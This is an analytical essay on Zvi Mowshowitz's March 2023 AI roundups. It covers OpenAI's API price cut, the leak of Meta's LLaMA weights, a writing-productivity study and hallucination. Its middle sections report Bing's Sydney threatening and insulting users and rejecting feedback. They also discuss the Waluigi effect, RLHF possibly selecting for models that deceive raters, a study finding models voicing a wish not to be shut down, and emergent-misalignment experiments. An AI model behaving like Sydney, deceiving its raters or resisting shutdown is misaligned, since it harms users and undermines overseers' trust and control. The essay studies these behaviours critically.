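# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of early March 2023, before GPT-4

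## The author, the two posts and the weeks they covered

*AI #2* and *AI #3* are long posts by the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the second and third in his series of roundups of news about artificial intelligence. Published on 2 and 9 March 2023, each collects what companies, researchers and commentators had done and written in the preceding days, with Mowshowitz's opinion on nearly every item. They appeared after the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and before it released the much stronger model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In those weeks many people outside the field first encountered the argument that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz took that argument seriously and thought it highly probable, though not close to certain, that building transformative AI would go catastrophically wrong, especially if it happened soon.

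Before he became known as a writer, Mowshowitz was a trader and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally. From 2020 he wrote weekly posts on Covid for his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, going through new data and official statements and saying which he believed. He began covering AI the same way in February 2023, with *AI #1: Sydney and Bing*. He published the posts on Substack, on an older WordPress site and on LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* later introduced him as a "superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine". Nathan Labenz, whose threads on OpenAI's prices take up a good deal of space in both March posts, also interviewed him, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*.

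In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz described himself more modestly, as an amateur. He warned that writing quickly left experts little time to correct him before publication, and disclosed that he owned shares in Microsoft and Google. He has continued the series since, and writes separate long posts about important new models.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
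| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing |
| 16–17 February | The New York Times prints a long transcript in which the chatbot, under its internal name Sydney, declares its love for a reporter; Microsoft limits the length of chats |
| 21 February | Mowshowitz publishes *AI #1* |
| 24 February | Meta, Facebook's parent company, announces its language model LLaMA; OpenAI publishes "Planning for AGI and Beyond" |
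| 1 March | OpenAI lets other companies build on ChatGPT, at a tenth of the earlier price |
| 2 March | Mowshowitz publishes *AI #2* |
| 3 March | LLaMA is circulating on BitTorrent, outside Meta's control |
| 9 March | Mowshowitz publishes *AI #3* |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, and Microsoft had answered ChatGPT with a product of its own after only 69. Mowshowitz opened *AI #3* by welcoming readers to "week three of the AI era", which was a joke about his own series but also roughly how the period felt to people following it. Not everyone felt that way. In *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, Bashir (2023) responded to OpenAI's statement of 24 February by arguing that models of this type have fundamental limitations, and that people might do better to drop the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly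 all intellectual work) and say what they mean. GPT-4 was out by the time of Mowshowitz's next roundup, *AI #4: Introducing GPT-4*.

### Models, weights and access

Nearly everything in the two posts concerns large language models (LLMs), which are programs that predict text. Developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, pieces averaging about three quarters of an English word, and run the model over it. At each point, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Mathematically, training lowers the average of a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. To write text, the model picks a token according to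 its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A program trained in this way continues a text rather than answering a person, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the further training that turned such programs into assistants. Mowshowitz explained it as a loop in which the model produces outputs, people judge each one good or bad, and the model changes a little to reflect their judgments. This repeats until they approve of enough of what they see. Laboratories usually add a stage that his sketch leaves out. They train a second model to predict what the human raters would prefer, and that model does most of the scoring.

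Both versions have the weakness he pointed to. RLHF rewards what raters approve of, whether or not it is true or good for them, and gives the developer little control over how the model arrives at its answers. He expected a sufficiently intelligent system to win approval by deceiving its raters into thinking it shared their aims.

People can use a finished model either through an API or by getting a copy of its weights. An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends text to the developer's computers and gets the model's reply, usually for a fee per token. The developer can raise that fee, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove whatever restraints the developer built in, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. OpenAI sold access to its models and kept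 the weights, while Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers and then lost control of them.

### What went into a roundup

Mowshowitz began each post with a ranking. The leading items in *AI #2* were the ChatGPT API with its price cut, Elon Musk's plan to found another AI company because he thought ChatGPT too "woke", OpenAI's statement on AGI, and signs that Chinese censorship would hold back Chinese chatbots. *AI #3*, a week later, led with the leak of LLaMA. Second was Microsoft's quick fix after Eliezer Yudkowsky asked that its chatbot stop claiming to be conscious. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Third was a Google paper reporting good results on medical questions. But Mowshowitz called the "Waluigi effect" the most important item. This is the hypothesis that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easy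 to bring out.

After the summary come near-term developments, then extinction risk, then jokes. Mowshowitz's first attempt at this order, in *AI #2*, was rough. In the LessWrong copy's contents list, deepfakes and bots are the 11th of 22 sections, inside the block he reserved for long-term questions and the destruction of "all value in the universe". In *AI #3* he moved that subject to the near-term part, which grew from eight sections to sixteen, while the block on long-term danger shrank from eleven to eight by his numbering. He thought the structure was settling, though he admitted that the Waluigi effect belonged in both parts.

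His headings use terms of his own. "Mundane utility" is the ordinary usefulness of AI, such as finding a fact, planning a business or fixing code. Under this heading he passed on tips, including the business professor Ethan Mollick's advice to edit a draft together with ChatGPT instead of asking for a new one each time. He also reported his own experience, good and bad. He tried a word processor with a built-in AI assistant and almost never kept a sentence it wrote, but he found that ChatGPT saved him a lot of time in programming, even allowing for its false answers.

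*AI #3* covers an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and offered ChatGPT to a random half. Time taken fell by 0.8 standard deviations, quality rose by 0.4, and the weaker writers gained most. Mowshowitz accepted the result but focused on the follow-up two weeks later, when only 33 per cent of the people who had been offered ChatGPT were using it in their jobs. He concluded that the test tasks, which rewarded competent generic prose, did not represent real work well. That is plausible, and Noy also thought that ChatGPT lacked the detailed knowledge real jobs require. But two weeks is a short time to change a working habit, and some employers were forbidding the tool, as Mowshowitz had reported of banks the week before.

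Mowshowitz uses "AI NotKillEveryoneism" for the concern that AI will cause human extinction. He wanted a separate term because "AI safety" had come to cover chatbots that say racist things or make inequality worse, which he called very real but different problems. With the two labels, he could recommend a product and deplore the race that produced it without combining those judgments into one verdict. He could also treat Sydney's threats as harmless in themselves but valuable as a warning.

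The third label, "bad takes", is less neutral. It heads the part of each post in which he answers people who dismiss extinction risk, so readers see his verdict before they see the argument. By *AI #3* he had drawn up a list of nearly thirty such arguments. He promised that none was a straw man and that he would add only claims he had seen someone make in 2023.

### Hanson's complaint

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had debated Yudkowsky on the future of AI years before, objected to *AI #1*. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson said the post made it look as though reasonable people were worried and unworried people had only bad arguments, when the real dispute was over how worried to be. Mowshowitz called the objection very reasonable. He granted that sensible positions exist along most of the range from certain doom to a good outcome, and named the alignment researcher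 Paul Christiano as a well-informed person who expects things to turn out fine.

He then argued that the dispute over numbers matters less than it seems. If an oracle told him that AI, once built, had exactly a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything of value, or even 50 per cent, he would count that as great news but would still want the problem to dominate everyone's thinking. He would agree that it should not if the chance were one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, because letting a tiny probability of a vast loss dictate one's priorities is the error philosophers call Pascal's mugging. But he had seen no argument he considered reasonable for figures that low.

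All this may be right, but it doesn't answer Hanson's complaint, which was about the sample. A reader could accept the whole argument about the oracle and still have taken from *AI #1* a false idea of what informed sceptics believe. Mowshowitz replied that he was quoting prominent people, including the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft, and that good sceptical arguments were neither new nor in circulation. The first point is fair. When Microsoft's chief executive says that the way to deal with runaway AI is to make sure it never runs away, the remark deserves attention because of who made it. The second is harder to accept, because in the same post Mowshowitz picked Hanson as the sceptic most likely to be able to state the worried side's case accurately. He also broke his own rule against singling out obscure people by including a follower who put the chance of extinction at zero.

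Mowshowitz gave a better answer a week later, with a new section in *AI #3* for "relatively reasonable" sceptics. It opens with Hanson's own position but is mostly about Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who put the risk at about 2 per cent. Even so, cruder versions of two of Aaronson's arguments appear a little further down, on the list of bad takes. One is that failing to build AI is also dangerous, and Mowshowitz had just said that this was at minimum the right question to ask.

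### Other readers, and advice for the worried

Most of the 18 comments under the LessWrong copy of *AI #2* do not dispute its main argument, but a few correct details. One reader doubted that China was short of good text for training models, and traced the claim to a single Chinese journalist's lament about declining online discussion. Mowshowitz had partly relied on this shortage in judging China's prospects. Other readers responded to his remark that nobody knew a useful way to detect AI-written text. One wrote that OpenAI could mark its own output with a hidden statistical fingerprint, though this would not catch text from other companies' models. Another asked why OpenAI did not simply keep a database of everything its models had written.

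On Substack, a reader of *AI #3* objected to Mowshowitz's proposal that magazines swamped with machine-written stories require a refundable $20 deposit from unknown authors. The reader pointed out that writers have spent a generation teaching beginners that a publisher who asks for money is a fraud. The broadest criticism had come earlier, under *AI #1*, from someone who knew Mowshowitz's Covid posts. This reader compared them with the newsletter of the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, who gave up detail and precision for readability and changed some minds that way. The reader thought that warnings about AI needed a public voice like hers, and that essays like Mowshowitz's were very hard to share with friends.

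Alongside *AI #2*, Mowshowitz published a short-form post, *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, for people who were frightened by AI or unsure how to plan. He told them that transformative AI in their lifetimes was not inevitable, since developers might run out of training data and ways to improve their systems. He advised them to go on living a normal life, which included saving for retirement, pursuing a career and having children, and to avoid drastic, irreversible steps. He thought disaster highly probable if such AI arrived soon, but even then people would lose fairly little by having saved for retirement, and they would be in real trouble without savings if the world did not end. He also thought that a normal life was better for people's state of mind and kept up the friendships and working ties they would need in either case.

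## Why Bing's chatbot misbehaved

Many of the people who became frightened of AI in February 2023 had just read messages Bing's chatbot had sent to users. Mowshowitz collected the worst cases in *AI #1*. When someone asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus and added, "You have not been a good user." It told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its confidential instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

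Some users had steered the chatbot into misbehaving. The New York Times reporter it declared its love to had first asked about its "shadow self", and Mowshowitz thought its dark fantasies were a very good answer to that question. But the person who wanted film times hadn't steered it at all. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per chat and fifty per day, and restricted what the chatbot could write about itself.

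### A complaint from November

A week later, Mowshowitz added that Microsoft had been testing some version of Sydney for a year. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quoted a tweet from Mikhail Parakhin, the head of Microsoft's web services, that said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

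*20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) linked to a thread on Microsoft's support forum dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. In it, a user in India complained that a new Bing chat mode was rude. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, or at least offered it feedback, it replied that it was "perfect and superior" and did not want feedback. The customer service representative who answered the complaint asked whether this was a Bing issue. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) took its headline from another of the chatbot's replies. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

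Mowshowitz acknowledged that the product had probably changed radically when Microsoft upgraded the model, and that a larger audience always finds new problems. Still, he did not find it reassuring that the company had missed this one.

How much Microsoft should have learned from the complaint depends on which model prompted it. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the public preview had been running on it all along, GeekWire reported, a period Fortune (2023) put at five weeks. Accounts of the Indian tests conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that some of his colleagues had believed those tests used GPT-4, and that Microsoft ran them without approval from a safety board the two companies shared. In the NZ Herald's version of the story, a Microsoft spokesman replied that the tests had used no OpenAI model. A version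 reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024) says only that he "initially" denied it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 that supports Kokotajlo's account. If that investigation is right, Microsoft was warned about nearly the same system eleven weeks before launching it. The warning concerned an older, different system if the spokesman's first account is right, though the behaviour was strikingly similar.

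### Three hours to fix a claim of consciousness

Early in March, Yudkowsky asked that Sydney not claim to be conscious. Mowshowitz did not think it was conscious, but he thought the request was a reasonable minimum test. In his view, a company that can't stop its chatbot from making that claim hasn't aligned it (made it behave as its makers intend) well enough to offer it to the public. Microsoft changed the chatbot's answer about three hours later.

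"I am unironically giddy about this," Mowshowitz wrote. He cared little about the particular patch, but he was delighted that a large company had noticed a problem of this kind and responded within an afternoon, after overlooking the November complaint altogether. However, the November complaint came from an unknown user on a support forum, while the March one came from a famous critic whom Microsoft's staff evidently read.

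The patch changed what the chatbot wrote about consciousness, but nobody could tell from it whether the original claim was true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since taken a different approach. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has any kind of consciousness or moral status. It says it could train Claude to deny these things confidently, but the evidence doesn't support such confidence. It also doesn't count Claude's own reports as evidence, because training shapes them. By that reasoning, the fix showed only that Microsoft could control what the chatbot said, which is roughly what Mowshowitz was praising.

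### Luigi and Waluigi

In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz relayed an explanation for the chatbot's hostility from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern suggested that Microsoft had no time to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF and shipped a GPT-4 model hastily fine-tuned on sample dialogues, while live web searches added unpredictable text to its prompts. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised against using the model in Bing without further training, which supports Gwern's claim of haste. It remains unclear whether the model had received any RLHF.

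By *AI #3*, Mowshowitz preferred the Waluigi effect, and called it by far the best explanation he had seen. The name comes from a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo, which borrows the Nintendo character Luigi and his villainous double. Mowshowitz boiled the post down to an argument that runs like this:

1. To predict the next token well, a model must in effect simulate whoever is producing the text. It infers from the words so far what sort of character is speaking.
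2. Describing a good character takes a lot of information, because helpfulness or honesty is a complicated idea. Once the model has that description, the opposite character costs almost nothing extra. One only has to flip the sign.
3. Villains often pretend to be good, especially in fiction, so good behaviour fits both characters.
4. A hero would never do certain things, so one slip reveals the villain. The slip then becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, and more villainy follows.

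From this he concluded that bad characters are "attractors", easy to fall into and hard to leave. The same reasoning applied to users' tricks for getting past the restrictions on ChatGPT and Bing, which were easy to evade in those weeks.

The second step is K(Waluigi | Luigi) ≪ K(Waluigi), where K is the length of the shortest possible description. This means that Waluigi takes much less to describe once Luigi has been described. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the shorter description matters only for characters that would otherwise be hard to draw out of the model. If a trait is simple, and it and its opposite are both common in the training text, then training for the trait shouldn't make the opposite easier to bring out. Rudeness is surely such a trait, since a model trained on internet text can imitate a rude person without first being given a description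 of politeness.

### What one slip proves

The third and fourth steps are claims about evidence, and Bayes' rule can test them. Suppose there is initially a 5 per cent chance that the character is bad, a bad character slips in 10 per cent of its turns, and a good one never slips. Then a single slip makes it certain that the character is bad.

Clean turns count as evidence as well, though. A bad character gets through 20 turns without a slip with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, while a good one always does. The chance that the character is bad after 20 clean turns is therefore

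(0.05 × 0.12) / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.6 per cent.

If the good character also slips, in 1 per cent of turns, a slip raises the chance of a bad character from 5 per cent to only 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 34 per cent. Twenty clean turns after the slip lower that chance to about 7 per cent. The table adds two cases in which the bad character is far better at acting good.

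| Bad character slips | Good character slips | Chance it is bad after one slip | Chance it is bad after 20 clean turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of turns | never | 100% | 0.6% |
| 10% of turns | 1% of turns | 34% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% of turns | never | 100% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% of turns | 1% of turns | 0.5% | 5.9% |

So a slip proves that a character is bad only if good characters never slip, and a long conversation without slips leaves room for suspicion only if the bad character mimics a good one almost perfectly. In the last row, the bad character slips less often than the good one, so a slip is a reason to trust the character. Mowshowitz's claim that every Luigi turns out to be a Waluigi on a long enough time horizon doesn't follow in any of these cases. If good characters never slip and 5 per cent of characters are bad, at most 5 per cent of conversations will reveal a bad character, however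 long they last.

The claim partly holds, because a language model takes in only a limited amount of text. If it considers just the last 20 turns, earlier good behaviour no longer counts, and its estimate of the chance that it is playing a bad character can't fall below 0.6 per cent. Each new turn then carries a chance of about 1 in 1,600 that the model writes a slip, and given enough turns it will write one. If it goes on misbehaving, the slips fill those 20 turns and keep it misbehaving. But Sydney became hostile in far fewer than 1,600 turns. Something in its training, its instructions or its users' messages must have made a bad character fairly likely from the start, and the attractor argument doesn't explain that.

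### Does RLHF make it worse?

Mowshowitz's largest conclusion was that, if the theory was correct, RLHF was "irreparably inadequate" as a solution to alignment, because raters who select for a Luigi also select for a Waluigi that acts like one. In that case, he wrote, RLHF might even lead to futures worse than extinction by producing sign errors.

The first half of this argument is sound. A model might have 100 possible characters: 94 good ones, five bad ones that slip, and one bad one, the perfect mimic, that never slips in front of a rater. Training that removes everything the raters dislike leaves 95 characters, one of them bad. RLHF can't remove this most dangerous character by this method. But the share of bad characters has fallen from 6 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the perfect mimic is hardly more common than before. To show that RLHF makes matters worse, one needs a reason to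 think that training creates mimics or improves them. Sydney is poor evidence for that, since on Gwern's account it had skipped RLHF, just as the leaked LLaMA had.

As experimental support, Mowshowitz cited late-2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, who had a language model write large sets of test questions and put them to models of different sizes with different amounts of RLHF. More RLHF made some worrying answers more common, including a stated wish not to be shut down. Mowshowitz said these were exactly the behaviours the theory predicts, but his list doesn't fit the theory well. It includes awareness of being a language model, which developers want in an assistant, and skill in decision theory, which isn't the opposite of helpfulness. Even a sincerely helpful model might wish to stay on so that it could keep helping. The study found that RLHF can bring unwanted traits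 with it, but not that those traits were the opposites of the trained ones.

### Later experiments on bad characters

Stronger evidence that models work with something like characters came in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others is called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where users asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, which changed what the code implied about the person supplying it.

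That control fits the first step of Nardo's argument very well but doesn't test the rest. Betley and colleagues trained a model towards bad behaviour and got more of it, whereas the Waluigi effect concerns training towards good behaviour.

OpenAI researchers then looked inside the model for a cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The misalignment increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. These characters were in the pre-training data, so the model had learned them from books and websites before anyone taught it to be an assistant. The finding therefore supports the idea of simulated characters, but it doesn't support the idea that defining a hero is what makes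 the villain available.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four models with open weights. It compared each model's internal features before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation had grown stronger, while those for safety and the assistant's identity had grown weaker. Adjusting single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. This looks like the contest between characters in Nardo's account, except that a mix of unpleasant characters wins rather than the assistant's exact opposite. The misalignment was also reversible, at least for researchers with access to the network's internals, but the experiments don't show whether a user could reverse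 it through conversation.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. In its experiments, models played a range of characters and answered questionnaires before and after such fine-tuning, with fine-tuning on harmless data as a control. After the harmful training, the characters were coarser and more binary. On this view, the model has partly lost the ability to play distinct characters, and some of what looks like a villain emerging is a failure to hold any role. This would be a difficulty for the Waluigi account, which depends on the model being a skilled mimic.

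*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents a model mathematically as a combination of several personas and derives how they shift when someone constrains the whole. This gives the Waluigi effect a precise possible mechanism, but a derivation can't establish that trained networks divide up in this way. None of the studies above ran the direct experiment, which would measure how much effort it takes to elicit the opposite of each trained trait from the same model before and after RLHF.

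### "I don't know"

Sydney's insistence that it was still 2022 was also a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Mowshowitz was much more hopeful about this problem. Hanson had doubted that chatbots would have much economic effect because they made so many false statements. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #2* that he expected dramatic improvement within a few years. He didn't expect chatbots to become as reliable as people demand self-driving cars be, but he wrote that cutting the rate of false statements from 20 per cent to 2 per cent "seems super doable", and he thought he could do it himself with one excellent software engineer.

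Mowshowitz proposed changing what RLHF rewards. He said developers should hire raters who check facts, punish false statements harshly and give generous partial credit for "I don't know" or "my best guess is X". He thought this would work on systems like ChatGPT, but not on much more capable ones, which he expected to deceive their raters.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025, reached a similar diagnosis. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses scores best. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If *t* is 75 per cent, the deduction is three points. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is more than zero only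 if *p* is above 75 per cent. Mowshowitz's partial credit creates the same kind of threshold. He meant it for the raters, while OpenAI's researchers put much of the blame on the public leaderboards developers use to compare their models.

OpenAI illustrated the point by comparing two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 got about as many right (22 per cent) but only 26 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52 per cent.

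The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" above 50 per cent for some leading models, but this is weak evidence against the forecast. The firm counts wrong guesses as a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 20 makes 12 false statements. One that gets 50 right and guesses wrongly on 30 per cent of the rest makes 15, though its rate is half as high. The firm also chooses hard questions, whereas Mowshowitz named no test and seems to have meant ordinary use.

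His 2 per cent therefore can't be checked against this rate, which bears more directly on his remedy. By the same count, OpenAI's older model scored about 99 per cent on its test and the newer one about 33 per cent, although both answered about as many questions correctly. The scores differed because the newer model more often said that it didn't know.

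## The ChatGPT price cut and the leaked LLaMA weights

In early March 2023, outside developers gained two cheap ways to build on a language model. OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT on 1 March, and by 3 March anyone could download Meta's LLaMA from a file-sharing network. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's move would matter a great deal, and he mocked Meta for the leak.

### A million words for $2.70

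OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* priced GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of the company's existing GPT-3.5 models. A million English words are about 1.33 million tokens, so processing them cost about $2.70, compared with about $27 on the older models. OpenAI also reported that it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 per cent since December, and presented the low price as passing on the saving. Mowshowitz merged the two figures when he wrote that the price of using ChatGPT had fallen by 90 per cent, since ChatGPT had no API price before that day.

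Mowshowitz inferred from the size of the price cut that OpenAI wanted to deter competitors, though he also assumed that its costs had fallen dramatically. He argued that a company with a very popular product would cut its price by 90 per cent to make anyone thinking of competing do something else, rather than to maximise revenue. If that was the aim, it failed with the big rivals. Anthropic began selling access to its own model, Claude, two weeks later.

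Mowshowitz added that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI was losing money on every request. The announcement gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI suggested that customers using more than about 450 million tokens a day might save money by renting dedicated machines. According to the forum post *OpenAI add gpt-3.5-turbo*, that many tokens cost $900 at the new price. If renting became cheaper at that point, a dedicated machine or group of machines presumably cost about $900 a day and could handle at least that load. Shared machines that were equally busy would have earned OpenAI just as much. So unless OpenAI was also renting out dedicated machines at a loss, it was probably losing money only when shared machines were partly idle.

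In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would no longer train on text sent through the API unless the customer agreed, and would by default keep it for only 30 days. Nathan Labenz took this to mean that OpenAI didn't need the data. Mowshowitz thought that was impossible. In his view, the logs were valuable because they would let OpenAI copy its customers' prompts, and with them their products. He thought start-ups knew this, so OpenAI had to make the promise before a competitor did. OpenAI credited feedback from developers, which fits his reading but doesn't show what the developers were afraid of. Some may have had confidential documents to protect.

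His firmest prediction about prices was that more large cuts would follow, and they did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The 7-cent model came from Google, one of the companies that OpenAI's March 2023 cut was supposedly meant to discourage. That cut, to $2, accounts for the first tenfold drop, and the price fell almost 30-fold more over the next nineteen months.

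The best models didn't get cheaper in this way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens, five times the ChatGPT price of March 2023. Mowshowitz had expected customers to pay for quality. He wrote that for most purposes he would choose a slightly better model at ten times the price.

### What the writing experiment measured

The value of cheap text to an employer depends on what workers can do with it. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how ChatGPT affected people's work on press releases, short reports and delicate emails. People offered ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others. ChatGPT also raised the average grade from 3.8 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

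Mowshowitz doubted that the tasks resembled real work. He also found it odd that a person who scored one point higher than another on the first task scored 0.49 points higher on the second without ChatGPT, and still scored 0.25 points higher with it. He reasoned that if people were just pasting in the question and copying out the answer, skill should have mattered much less than that, so they must still have been contributing something.

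The arithmetic supported him at the time. About a fifth of the group chose not to use ChatGPT. If skill made no difference among the rest, the advantage should have been about 0.2 × 0.49, or 0.10. But in the revised paper, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang put the two figures at 0.41 and 0.14, and the same calculation predicts 0.08 for the second. They also had graders mark raw ChatGPT output, which scored as well as what the participants handed in, so people contributed very little on these tasks. MIT Alumni's *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks* reports that the study appeared in the journal Science on 14 July 2023, with the headline results restated as 40 per cent less time and 18 per cent higher quality.

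The revised paper also helps answer his other question, why so few people were using ChatGPT at work two weeks later. By then 34 per cent of those who had been offered it were using it, against 18 per cent of the control group. After two months the figures were 42 and 27 per cent. About a third of the non-users said it wasn't useful in their jobs, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers. Another third didn't know about it or had no account, and the rest couldn't use it at work because their employer forbade it or the service was usually unavailable. Mowshowitz's explanation, that real jobs call for more than generic prose, therefore applies to only about a third of them. But Noy and Zhang agreed with him about the tasks and expected smaller gains in the real economy.

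### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, announced a model in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (weights). Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and company laboratories could apply for a copy. Meta decided case by case, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

The model was appealing because it performed well for its size. The usual advice was to balance a model's size against the amount of training text within a fixed training budget. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLaMA* that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model costs more to train to a given level of performance because it needs longer training, but it costs less to run. They reported that their 13-billion-parameter version, trained on a trillion tokens, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3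 on most benchmarks.

The tables in "LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" support its claim that LLaMA-13B outperforms the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, though often by small margins. On the nine tests of common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension with scores for both models, LLaMA-13B won seven, four of them by less than three points. The GPT-3 scores came from earlier publications. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and ChatGPT ran on a successor. Mowshowitz's verdict on LLaMA, "not top notch but still pretty decent", was about right.

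He also wrote that the weights were on BitTorrent "within 24 hours", but it took about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the first post, on the message board 4chan, to 3 March, seven days after the announcement. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to a Thursday, presumably 2 March, which would be six days after. The error doesn't affect his point that a restriction to researchers would fail.

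Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes Meta's attempt to contain the leak with a copyright complaint, which took one user's copy off the software site GitHub. In a transcript of an interview with The Verge, the independent researcher shawwn explained why such efforts didn't work. Whoever made the torrent had accidentally included the download link from Meta, so shawwn fetched the files from the company's servers and told everyone else how. Meta disabled the link within two hours, but shawwn spent 90 minutes copying everything to a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads and posted a new link. A torrent also doesn't need a host, because everyone who downloads the files can pass them on, so Meta would have had to find and delete every copy to recall the model.

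Touvron and colleagues trained the largest version of LLaMA for about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. At the $2 an hour that shawwn quoted for renting one processor, this would have cost about $2 million, not counting staff or failed experiments.

Mowshowitz was most struck that LLaMA had not gone through RLHF, "so you can get it to do absolutely anything". Users could easily get round ChatGPT's restrictions, so the difference was smaller than it sounds, though OpenAI could at least patch a particular trick or close an account. The lack of further training also made LLaMA awkward to use, because a user had to write an opening such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let it continue. Many early testers thought the model was bad. According to shawwn, Meta's sample code had poor settings and nothing to stop the model from repeating itself,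 and better settings brought the output close to GPT-3's.

### The case for letting people have it

Meta justified sharing LLaMA by arguing that outsiders couldn't study or fix a model they couldn't run. Few researchers could afford to train one, which had slowed work on bias, toxic output and false statements. Fortune (2023) described the same reasoning among advocates of openness in general, who wanted people outside the developer and its partners to look for flaws. Critics replied that openness also lets malicious users alter the tools.

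The researcher shawwn thought the benefits would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. He argued that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. But he worried about automated phone calls that could run all day, tricking elderly people out of their savings.

Mowshowitz largely agreed with him on that danger. In *AI #3* he cited a report of about 36,000 impersonation scams in the United States in a year, or about one victim per 9,000 people. He wrote that even a tenfold increase would be mostly fine, though he worried about the elderly. So he must have been less concerned about what criminals would do with LLaMA than about the leak helping people build further models, one of which he feared would eventually be dangerous. Evidence that LLaMA itself did little harm therefore isn't enough to answer him. An advocate of openness has to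 show either that open models don't speed up progress much or that developers will stop releasing weights in time.

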